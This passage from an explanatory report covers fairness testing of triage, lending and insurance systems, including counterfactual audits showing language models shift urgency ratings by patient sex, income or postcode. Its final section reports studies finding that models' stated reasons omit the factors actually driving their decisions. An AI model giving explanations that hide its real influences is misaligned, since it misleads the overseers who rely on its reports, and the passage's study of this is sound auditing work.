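They left out cases that would make no sense after the swap, such as pregnancy. Two reviewers checked 500 of the French rewrites and found no case where the model had changed or invented other clinical information. The rating model agreed with the nurses about as well as human experts agree with one another in published studies. The researchers then repeated the exercise with 76,432 visits to a Boston hospital.

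| | Bordeaux | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (share of pairs in which the rating changed) | 8.4% | 28.2% |
| Net shift towards a less urgent rating for the female version | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Average difference, in levels on a five-level scale | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Most of the changes cancelled out. Changing a man's record in Bordeaux to a woman's made the rating less urgent in 4.9 per cent of cases and more urgent in 3.6 per cent. The high flip rate in Boston therefore suggests an unstable model more than a strong bias against women.

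There is some evidence that the small net shift reflects the nurses' decisions. The shift appeared in cases that female nurses handled and almost disappeared in cases that male nurses handled, which would be odd if the language model alone had produced it. But the researchers trained the model only once, so another training run might give a different pattern.

The method is also sensitive to which part of the record is edited. When the researchers changed only the wording of the notes, ratings became more urgent on balance whichever way they swapped the sexes. When they changed only the box that records the patient's sex, ratings became less urgent, again whichever way they swapped it. They suggest that the two kinds of information influence the model differently. A simpler explanation is that the model handles these records erratically because its training data contained nothing like a record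 whose notes contradict its sex box.

Removing sex from the training data reduced the gap between men's and women's average predicted ratings on the Boston records from 0.033 levels to almost zero, without reducing the model's agreement with the nurses. But that agreement is a poor test, because the nurses' ratings may themselves be biased.

The study cannot show whether nurses treat women unfairly at the bedside. A nurse can see a patient's distress and hear how the patient speaks, but the model cannot. Swapping the patient's sex also leaves the rest of the notes unchanged, so if a nurse described a woman's chest pain less fully than a man's, both versions would contain the same weak description. Guerra-Adames and colleagues present their work as a feasibility study and say clinicians should rate the original and altered notes again without knowing the patient's sex.

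An audit of what happened to patients after triage can miss the same problem. Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling (2026), in *Fairness in Healthcare Processes*, analysed 413,893 emergency visits in Boston. At each urgency level, they compared lengths of stay, repeated steps and discharge decisions by sex, race, age, language and insurance. With so many visits, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so they sensibly judged each difference by its size. But they treated the urgency levels as correct. If nurses underrate the urgency of women's cases, the women at level 3 will be sicker than the men at level 3, and treating them equally will wrongly look fair.

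A panel of doctors, like the one in the earlier triage requirement, could judge the cases afresh, but three doctors spending five minutes on each of 1,000 records would need 250 hours in total. Hiding the patient's sex would keep the doctors from adding their own bias, but they would still depend on the nurse's notes.

The hospital can also look at what happened to patients later, such as whether they needed intensive care, but triage affects these outcomes. A patient rated urgent and treated quickly may recover so well that the rating looks like a false alarm.

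## How much data does a fairness test need, and what if group membership is unknown?

A test can miss a large gap between groups if it covers too few people, even when its labels are reliable. To compare false negative rates, a tester needs enough people who actually have the outcome, and they may be a small share of everyone tested.

### A sample-size calculation

Suppose a hospital's software looks for a condition that 5 per cent of emergency patients have, and it misses 10 per cent of cases in one group and 15 per cent in another. To work out how many patients it must test to detect this gap, the hospital first chooses a significance level and a power. The significance level is the chance of declaring a gap when none exists, usually set at 5 per cent. Power is the chance of detecting a real gap of a given size, usually set at 80 per cent.

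Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula. For two groups of equal size with miss rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of true cases needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power. Here the formula gives 2.8² × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05², or about 680 true cases in each group. One patient in 20 has the condition, so the hospital needs about 13,600 patients per group. At 15 minutes of doctors' time per record, a panel would need 6,800 hours to establish who had the condition in both groups.

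The required number rises steeply as the gap narrows.

| Miss rates to tell apart | True cases per group | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 196 | 3,920 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 13,600 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | 76,800 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,750 | 295,000 |

With only 100 true cases in each group, the hospital would have about a 19 per cent chance of detecting the five-point gap. The measured gap would have to exceed nine points to be statistically significant, so a significant result from a small test will usually be larger than the true gap.

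A fairness test needs more data when one group is much smaller than the other. If 10 per cent of patients belong to the group with the higher miss rate and the hospital includes patients in the test as they arrive, it needs about 86,000 in total. It needs about 27,200 if it samples equal numbers from each group instead.

The amount of data needed also depends on the fairness measure. On a model that predicts income from American census data, Singh and colleagues found that comparing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates. Demographic parity, which compares selection rates, also needs no outcome labels, so it is the easiest measure to test even where another measure fits the harm better.

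### Proving that a gap is small

As the triage example showed, "no significant difference" may mean only that the sample was too small. With 100 true cases per group, about four tests in five would miss the five-point gap. Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With millions of true cases, a significance test can flag a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly matters.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend an equivalence test instead, a method that drug regulators use to check that two medicines work alike. It starts from the assumption that the system is unfair:

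H₀: |gap| ≥ tolerance, against H₁: |gap| < tolerance

The system passes at the 5 per cent level only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance in both directions. The earlier triage requirement applied the same idea in only one direction.

An equivalence test can take a lot of data. Suppose a system misses 10 per cent of cases in both groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the gap is below five points, the developer needs about 620 true cases per group. For a tolerance of two points, the developer needs about 3,850. If the system instead misses 11 per cent in one group, so that the true gap is one point, the two-point tolerance requires about 11,600 per group.

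Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. A system passes if the interval lies entirely inside the tolerance and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. In the earlier triage example with a two-point tolerance, the tests on 200 and 2,000 urgent patients of each sex would both get this verdict. The hospital still could not launch the system, but it would know to gather more records before asking the developer to rebuild it.

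The burden of proof should depend on how the test result will be used. Singh and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor should have to show that the gap exceeds the tolerance, while internal testers may prefer to reverse the hypotheses and require evidence that the gap is within it. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) similarly separates certifying a violation, where the main concern is avoiding a false accusation, from screening for one, where noticing an emerging problem matters more. For example, a regulator should have to prove a violation before it fines a bank, whereas a hospital that wants to use new software on patients should have to prove that the gap is tolerable.

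A large sample does not help if testers calculate the uncertainty wrongly. Huang and Hooker examined car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois for the same imaginary driver at addresses across 923 postcodes. They looked for proxy discrimination by checking how much the estimated effect of a pricing factor changed once they accounted for race. The usual formula overstates the uncertainty in that change because it treats the estimates before and after accounting for race as independent, although both come from the same prices. It flagged none of the companies, while a corrected formula flagged 16.

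In a separate test that adjusted for average local claims costs and for whether the postcode was in Chicago, every company charged more in postcodes where most residents were not white, by $34 to $158 a year. The insurance industry disputes the adjustment for claims costs, because average costs may not match each company's own risks. The data also describe postcodes rather than individual customers, so they cannot show whether any one insurer discriminates.

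### Many groups at once

A hospital that compares two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and people with and without a disability has 80 combinations to check. Even if the software is fair to all of them, the hospital should expect about four false alarms if it tests each at the 5 per cent level.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each combination must then meet a level of 0.06 per cent, and detecting the five-point gap between two groups takes about 1,580 true cases in each group, up from 680. But a hospital with 100,000 patients a year would have only about 60 true cases in an average combination. If the software missed six of the 60, the real miss rate could plausibly be between 5 and 20 per cent.

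*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes two ways to judge such small groups. The "optimist" presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and the "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair. Suppose a model must be at least 70 per cent accurate for every group. For a group of 1,000 people, the optimist would object if measured accuracy fell below about 67 per cent. For a group of 20, it would have to fall to about 50 per cent. By the same calculation, the pessimist would require 17 correct decisions out of 20, or 85 per cent. The optimist's rule gives small minorities almost no protection, but the pessimist's could block a good system indefinitely. Hospitals can reduce the problem by pooling several years of records or sharing results, provided they use the same software in similar ways.

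The choice of statistical test also matters. *FairTree* (2026) reports that, in simulated audits of groups of different sizes, a permutation test had almost no power to detect moderate gaps. This test shuffles group membership to see what gaps chance would produce. A fluctuation test, which looks for a systematic shift in a model's errors as a characteristic changes, still worked well when the smaller group had 100 of 500 people.

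Testing fewer groups reduces false alarms but can hide serious unfairness. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that approves Black men and white women and rejects everyone else, in a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Testing by race alone or gender alone would show equal approval rates, even though the system rejects every Black woman and every white man.

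| Approval rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A tester who compares men with women, and Black applicants with white ones, finds no gap. Real systems are rarely this extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar hidden violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues propose a measure that covers a very large collection of groups, such as every combination of race, sex, age and disability. For approval rates, subgroup fairness requires:

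(share of the population in group *g*) × |approval rate in *g* − overall approval rate| ≤ *γ*, for every group *g* in the collection

The tester chooses the limit *γ*. In the example above, Black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 percentage points below the average, so the left side is 0.125. A version for false positive rates counts only people who do not have the outcome.

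Multiplying by the group's size makes the measure practical, because nobody can estimate rates reliably in a tiny group, but it also weakens the protection for small groups. With *γ* at 0.01, the approval rate of a group with 20 per cent of applicants may differ from the average by up to five percentage points, while that of a group with 2 per cent may differ by up to 50.

The collection of groups to test must have limits. If testers could define groups after seeing the results, they could pick out the people whom a system misjudged and call the system unfair to them. Even a limited collection can be enormous, since 18 yes-or-no characteristics produce 262,144 full combinations.

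Testers can search such a collection of groups without checking every one. They train a second model to predict the system's decisions from protected characteristics alone. If a simple rule predicts those decisions better than always guessing the more common one, the system treats people who fit the rule differently from those who don't. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of rule. Ordinary prediction methods often work anyway, and the researchers used them successfully on crime data with 18 protected characteristics. But a badly treated group may still exist even if the search finds nothing.

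### Multicalibration

Multicalibration applies the same idea to scores. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, and can be defined by ordinary details such as job history as well as by protected characteristics.

This catches the crude score from the earlier example, which gave everyone in group B 60 per cent. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in B have held the same job for three years, and 320 of them would repay. Of the other 600, 280 would repay. The score is right on average for B but 20 points too low for those 400.

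The algorithm starts from any existing score and corrects it in steps:

1. Sort people into bands by score.
2. Within each band, compare the average score with the actual outcome rate for every sufficiently large group in the collection.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance for some group, shift the scores of its members in that band by the difference.
4. Sort people again and repeat until no group exceeds the tolerance.

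In the example, the lender raises the scores of the 400 people with steady jobs to 80 per cent and lowers the scores of the rest of B to 47 per cent. With a threshold of 70 per cent, it now approves the 400 people it used to refuse. The process has to end, because each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used the same fact to prove that the process need not reduce accuracy.

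*On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that methods which guarantee multicalibration typically need at least tens of thousands of records, or even hundreds of thousands. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found errors in subgroups that whole-population measures missed, but its measures were mostly noise unless adjusted for the uncertainty in each group.

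Companies made little use of multicalibration until recently. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta uses in hundreds of models and that does not require developers to name the groups in advance. The approach can therefore work at a very large scale, but few hospitals have as much data as Meta. Multicalibration does not make error rates equal across groups. It also assumes that the labels are correct, so it would not have fixed the care-management software that predicted spending instead of illness.

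### Checking continuously

If a bank repeats an ordinary fairness test every month at the 5 per cent level until it finds unfairness, it will eventually raise a false alarm about a fair system.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check after every decision. The auditor imagines starting with £1 and betting that the lender favours group A. Each round takes one new applicant from each group. If the bet is 20 per cent of the auditor's money, the money grows by 20 per cent when the lender approves only the applicant from A, and shrinks by 20 per cent when it approves only the one from B. Otherwise it stays the same. In symbols, where *Ŷ* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal:

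new wealth = old wealth × [1 + 0.2 × (*Ŷ*ᴀ − *Ŷ*ʙ)]

If the approval rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely and the auditor cannot expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then caps the chance of ever reaching £20 at one in 20, however long the betting lasts. The auditor can therefore declare a gap on reaching £20, with at most a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. For the lender that approves 78 per cent of group A and 54 per cent of group B, reaching £20 would typically take about 80 pairs of applicants.

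That figure applies when the auditor has guessed the right direction. In the full method, the auditor starts with a bet of zero and sets the size and direction of later bets from earlier results, so detection takes longer. To allow a tolerance, the auditor subtracts the tolerance from each difference and plays two games at once, one for each direction, with half the money in each.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated permutation tests on credit, census and health-insurance data. Repeating the permutation test without a correction produced far too many false alarms. With a correction that halved the significance level each time, the test detected unfairness more slowly than betting did. When they replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through the census data, betting kept false alarms within the limit, while the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded it. But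 betting may miss a gap that opens briefly and then closes.

Monitoring many groups brings back the problem of multiple tests. According to *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026), earlier sequential methods for auditing used a Bonferroni correction. An alternative is to combine the evidence from all the groups in one test of whether any of them has a problem, but an alarm then doesn't identify which group is affected.

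### Inferring race from names and addresses

All these tests assume that the tester knows who belongs to which group. US lenders often don't, because federal rules generally bar them from asking applicants about race except on mortgages. Many therefore estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

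Suppose 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, which add up to 1.8. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2/1.8, or 67 per cent. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname has no connection with neighbourhood.

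The simplest way to use these probabilities is to assign each applicant the most likely race, but the mistakes can shrink the measured gap. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of white applicants and 60 per cent of Black applicants. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are white, and a tenth of those labelled white are Black, the measured rates will be 78 and 65 per cent, a gap of 13 points instead of 20, provided the mislabelled people are typical of their real groups.

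Mislabelled people are often not typical of their group, and mislabelling them can then make the measured gap too large. For example, a town might have equal numbers of Black and white applicants, with 60 per cent of the Black applicants and 20 per cent of the white ones living in the north. The lender approves 60 per cent of northerners and 80 per cent of southerners, whatever their race. The true approval rates are 68 per cent for Black applicants and 76 per cent for white ones, a gap of eight points. If surnames reveal nothing, a tester guessing applicants' race from their addresses will label all northerners Black and all southerners white, and will measure a gap of 20 points.

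A tester can instead count each applicant partly in each group, weighted by the probabilities. In this town, that gives the correct gap of eight points because approval depends only on address. But if the lender also treated Black applicants worse than their white neighbours, the method would miss that part of the gap, because neighbours have the same probabilities.

More data will not correct such errors, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong figure. Huang and Hooker recommend documenting how testers inferred group membership and how accurate they expect the inferences to be. Where the law allows, a lender could also ask a random sample of applicants to state their race and compare the answers with the estimates, though people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer.

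### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

European data-protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so the restriction mainly affects tests for other kinds of discrimination. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for providers, the organisations that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

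Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
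4. It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Some of these conditions could make good testing harder. The fourth may prevent an outside auditor from examining the records directly, and the fifth may leave a provider without the data it needs to check whether a bias has returned.

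Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers), as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A bank that buys a credit model can therefore use applicants' ethnicity to test it for bias if it meets these conditions. But the extension "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so the bank can choose not to collect the data unless another law requires a test.

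The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) had supported the extension in principle. It came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions. They criticised the European Commission's proposal for weakening "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and for giving no examples of lower-risk systems that would justify using sensitive data. They also found it unclear whether "may" was meant to create a duty to test.

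The final text restores strict necessity, states that the extension creates no duty and gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. It only partly meets another of their requests, to limit the exception for lower-risk systems to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. It lists the kinds of harm that count but does not specify how serious they must be.

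## Do language models treat identical patients and applicants alike?

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a patient's notes or a loan application and recommend a decision. A counterfactual test checks whether a model treats people alike by giving it two versions of a case that differ only in a personal characteristic and comparing the decisions. This avoids two problems with other fairness tests. The tester chooses each person's group instead of having to infer it, and does not need to know the right decision, because both versions deserve the same one.

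### How a counterfactual test works

A test for bias against women in triage has five steps:

1. Take a realistic record that would make sense for either sex.
2. Write a second version that changes the patient's sex, name and pronouns but no symptom, vital sign or medicine.
3. Give both versions to the model with the same instructions and settings.
4. Submit a sample of unchanged records twice, to see how often the model's answer varies by chance.
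5. Count the pairs in which the rating differs, then count how many of those differences go against women and how many against men.

The fourth step matters because a language model can give different answers to the same question, even at settings meant to make it consistent. Suppose the rating differs in 120 of 1,000 pairs, a flip rate of 12 per cent, and that 40 ratings differ when the tester submits 1,000 unchanged records twice. Roughly 8 percentage points of the flip rate are then due to the patient's sex and 4 to noise.

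The flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it does not show which sex is rated less urgent more often. If the woman gets the less urgent rating in 75 of the 120 flipped pairs and the man in 45, the net shift against women is 30 pairs, or 3 percentage points. Noise should add about 20 pairs in each direction, which leaves this difference unchanged but makes the ratio look milder, at 75 to 45 instead of 55 to 25. A model with many flips but no net shift does not disadvantage women as a group, but it may still give individual patients a worse rating because of their sex.

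### Women and men in the emergency department

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, ran this kind of test on five language models. They took records from a Boston hospital, including each patient's complaint, vital signs, medicines, age and sex, and added invented first names because the records had none. When they swapped a patient's sex, they chose a new name typical of the same racial group. This gave 9,346 pairs. They tested each model with four sets of instructions and collected 374,275 ratings on the five-level American urgency scale, where level 1 is the most urgent. Before testing, they decided that a flip rate above 5 per cent would count as more than chance.

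| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate without name, age and sex | Pairs that went against the woman, for each that went against the man | Net shift against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

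The net shifts follow from the flip rates and ratios with standard instructions. The ratios for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral are close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference.

All five models exceeded the limit, and Young and Matthews conclude that all five respond systematically to gender. The flip rates do not support this for three of the models. The researchers measured noise only for Gemini, which changed its answer in 2 of 499 repeated cases, but the third column gives an indication of noise in the others. For those figures, the researchers deleted the patient's name, age and sex and made the pronouns neutral. This should leave both versions of a case identical, so any remaining flips would be noise. DeepSeek and Mistral flipped about as often as before, and Nemotron flipped more often. Noise could therefore explain all their flips, unless the shorter records made the models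 more erratic. Gemini's flips almost disappeared, so most of them probably came from the name and sex.

The evidence about the direction of the differences is stronger, because random variation would not consistently favour men. DeepSeek gave the less urgent rating to the woman more than twice as often as to the man, and the imbalance disappeared when the model could not see the patient's sex. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek's ratings vary on borderline cases anyway, and the patient's sex influences which rating it gives.

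The imbalance was worst for chest pain, where a missed heart attack can be fatal. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10, while Gemini's ratio was nearly 5 to 1. Gemini slightly favoured women under 45, but among patients 65 and over it undertriaged the woman about twice as often as the man.

Young and Matthews say their results are much larger than those of the earlier Bordeaux study, but they compare their ratios with a percentage, so the figures are not directly comparable.

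DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women but still passed a calibration check, so a hospital that tested only calibration would have approved it. The researchers compared the hospital's actual admission rates for women and men whom the model had put at the same level. The largest gap was 1.3 points, well within their limit of 3. DeepSeek passed because the check is too coarse to detect a bias of this size, not because of the conflict between measures that arises when base rates differ. The hospital admitted about 58 per cent of the patients whom DeepSeek put at level 2 and 43 per cent of those at level 3. If one in 20 of the women at level 3 really belonged at level 2, the admission rate for women at level 3 would rise by less than a point.

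The models were also not very accurate. Gemini did best, but matched the nurse's rating only 44 per cent of the time. It gave level 2 to 78 per cent of the patients whom nurses had rated level 1, the level for people who need immediate life-saving treatment.

### Income, insurance and postcodes

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution. They more often advised CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income ones.

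The models recommended more care for other groups, though not always to their benefit. A psychiatric referral prompted by a demographic label would not help a patient with a broken wrist, for example. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as for other patients.

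A model can also treat the same symptoms as more urgent when the patient is poor. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure in the skull. Wong then added a sentence about the patient's circumstances and ran each prompt many times to average out random variation.

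Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23 per cent of patients from "one of the nicer postcodes" to the emergency room, compared with 73 per cent of those in public housing. Its average rating of how dangerous the symptoms were hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63 per cent of patients with private insurance and all of those without insurance. Wong reports a weaker version of the same pattern in GPT-5.4-mini. But that model's lowest rate, 87 per cent, was for someone with two jobs and no insurance, so its results do not show a clear preference for poorer patients.

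Wong also tested whether a postcode alone had an effect, using a rich and a poor US ZIP code from each of six areas. Gemini sent 75 per cent of patients from the poor ZIP codes to the emergency room and 64 per cent of those from the rich ones, and the gap went in the same direction in all six areas. In New York, the figures were 77 per cent for the South Bronx and 61 per cent for the Upper East Side. Claude showed no gap. GPT-5.4-mini's 2-point gap was statistically significant overall but went in the expected direction in only two of the six areas. An audit that tested only stated characteristics would therefore miss that postcodes also affect Gemini's decisions.

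Sending poorer patients to the emergency room may be sensible, because an uninsured American may struggle to see a specialist but an emergency department has to treat everyone. Wong acknowledges this argument but replies that a ZIP code is weak evidence of an individual's access to care, and that patients cannot correct an assumption they do not know about. These symptoms also need urgent attention whatever the patient's income, so Gemini was undertriaging the richer patients. A clinic that wants to consider access could ask patients whether they can get an appointment.

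These results cover one set of symptoms, but a study of children's cases found a similar pattern. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models on 352 emergency records from a children's hospital dataset. They first ran each model five times on the same records and excluded MedGemma-4B-PT, which gave the same answer every time for less than 4 per cent of cases. They then added one line about the child's circumstances to each record and compared the new rating with the original. The table shows some results for the standard version of Qwen2.5-7B.

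| Line added to the record | Rating became less urgent | Rating became more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |

Signs of comfort generally lowered the urgency rating, while signs of hardship raised it. However, adding any line can change a model's ratings, so a change alone does not show bias. The fairest comparison is between two lines about the same characteristic. Adding that a child was white changed 16 per cent of this model's ratings, and adding that a child was Black changed 19 per cent. The net shift towards a less urgent rating was about 2 points in both cases, so there was little sign that the model treated Black and white children differently overall.

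Some models changed their ratings far more often when the researchers added the child's race or language. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, which Google developed for medical use, kept its original rating in only 28 per cent of cases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so in 47 per cent, so neither medical training nor a larger size guaranteed stable ratings.

Language models do not consistently favour poorer or richer patients. They sent some poorer patients to emergency care more readily, but in the study by Omar and colleagues they recommended more scans for richer patients. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found similarly mixed results. Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often, but rated women as needing less pain medication. The direction of a bias in one task therefore does not reliably predict its direction in another.

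### Do blinding and better instructions help?

The most obvious remedy is blinding, which means removing the characteristic before the model sees the case. In EQUITRIAGE this made the two versions identical, so any remaining difference should have been noise. Blinding barely reduced Gemini's agreement with the nurses, but it noticeably reduced DeepSeek's and cut Nemotron's by about half. The researchers also removed age, which is medically relevant, and this may explain part of the drop.

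They also tried removing only the name and sex. They report that an imbalance against women remained in DeepSeek and attribute it to age. But in this test they compared the blinded records with the originals, which still stated the patient's sex, so the imbalance may just be the original bias.

Blinding also leaves proxies in the record. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. Among equally urgent patients in the hospital's records, white patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance, so the model could favour white patients even if race were removed from the records. This evidence is only suggestive, because Zhang tested one older model on 220 records and arrival by ambulance may be a valid indicator of a patient's condition.

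Telling a model to be fair is easier than editing records, but the effects are unpredictable. When Young and Matthews told models not to let demographics influence their judgement, Gemini's bias against women shrank and DeepSeek's hardly changed. GPT-4.1-Nano had almost no net bias before the instruction but a bias of about 4 points against men after it, far more than chance would explain. Its flip rate rose from 10 to 38 per cent, but repeat tests would be needed to tell how much of that rise reflects sensitivity to sex and how much is noise.

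Wong instructed the models to judge urgency without considering occupation, insurance or address. This eliminated Claude's gap for stated circumstances and cut Gemini's average postcode gap from 11.4 to 5.8 points, but Gemini's gap in the San Francisco Bay Area grew. In the children's study, the models were already instructed to ignore race, insurance, housing and similar details, but they still reacted to these details.

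Asking the models to reason step by step made their decisions worse in EQUITRIAGE. All five agreed less with the nurses, and Gemini put 93 per cent of patients at the most urgent level. The other four models' flip rates rose to between 47 and 64 per cent. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, but it flipped so much more often that the net shift against women roughly doubled, to 8.6 points. Young and Matthews call this a fundamental limitation of prompted reasoning. That goes too far, because they tried only one such prompt and did not test any models built to reason before answering.

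Further training on triage cases gave the most encouraging result. Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on expert examples and a large set of cases rated by nurses. The share of ratings that changed when they added a line of context fell from 16 to 5 per cent. To check that the model had not just learned to ignore additions, they also added signs of real danger. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, the trained model raised the urgency in every case, compared with 86 per cent before the training. Any counterfactual test should include a check like this, because otherwise a model that gives everyone the same rating would pass.

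### Do the stated reasons reveal the bias?

Reading the model's explanations would not have revealed the bias in Wong's study. None of Gemini's 2,100 responses to prompts with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost or location. The explanations listed the same medical warning signs whether or not Gemini sent the patient to the emergency room.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed an automated method to find influences that a model does not mention. It does not need a list of suspected biases. Applied to loan applications, it works as follows:

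1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests details that might sway a decision, without seeing the tested model's answers.
2. For each suggestion, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the detail and one that removes it. Another check discards suggestions where the edits also change something else. This check removed 42 per cent of them.
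3. The tested model decides on both versions and explains its reasoning.
4. A statistical test checks whether the changed decisions favour one version.
5. Another language model reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. If it cites the detail as a reason more than 30 per cent of the time, the method drops that detail, because the influence is not hidden.

The fourth step uses McNemar's test. If *b* is the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the detail, and *c* is the number in which it approves only the version without it, the test calculates:

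(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose that adding a detail to 2,500 applications changes 150 decisions, 100 in the applicant's favour and 50 against. The test statistic is (100 − 50)²/150, or 16.7. For a single test at the 5 per cent level, anything above 3.84 is significant. If the method tests 50 details, the Bonferroni correction lowers the level to 0.1 per cent and raises the threshold to 10.8, which 16.7 still exceeds. The detail raises the approval rate by 50/2,500, or 2 percentage points. The statistic would be zero if equal numbers of decisions changed in each direction, however many changed, so the test detects a net shift in one direction but not instability.

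The researchers tested seven models on university admissions, 1,336 job applications and 2,500 loan applications. Where the method found a hidden effect, the table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the version with the woman, the Black-sounding name or the minority applicant. Some cells give a range because the method tested the same characteristic in several ways.

| Model | Hiring: women | Hiring: Black applicants | Loans: women | Loans: ethnic minorities |
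|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 | 2.1 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – | 2.7–2.8 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 | 1.5–1.7 | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 | 2.1 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 | 2.2 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 | – | 3.7–6.0 |

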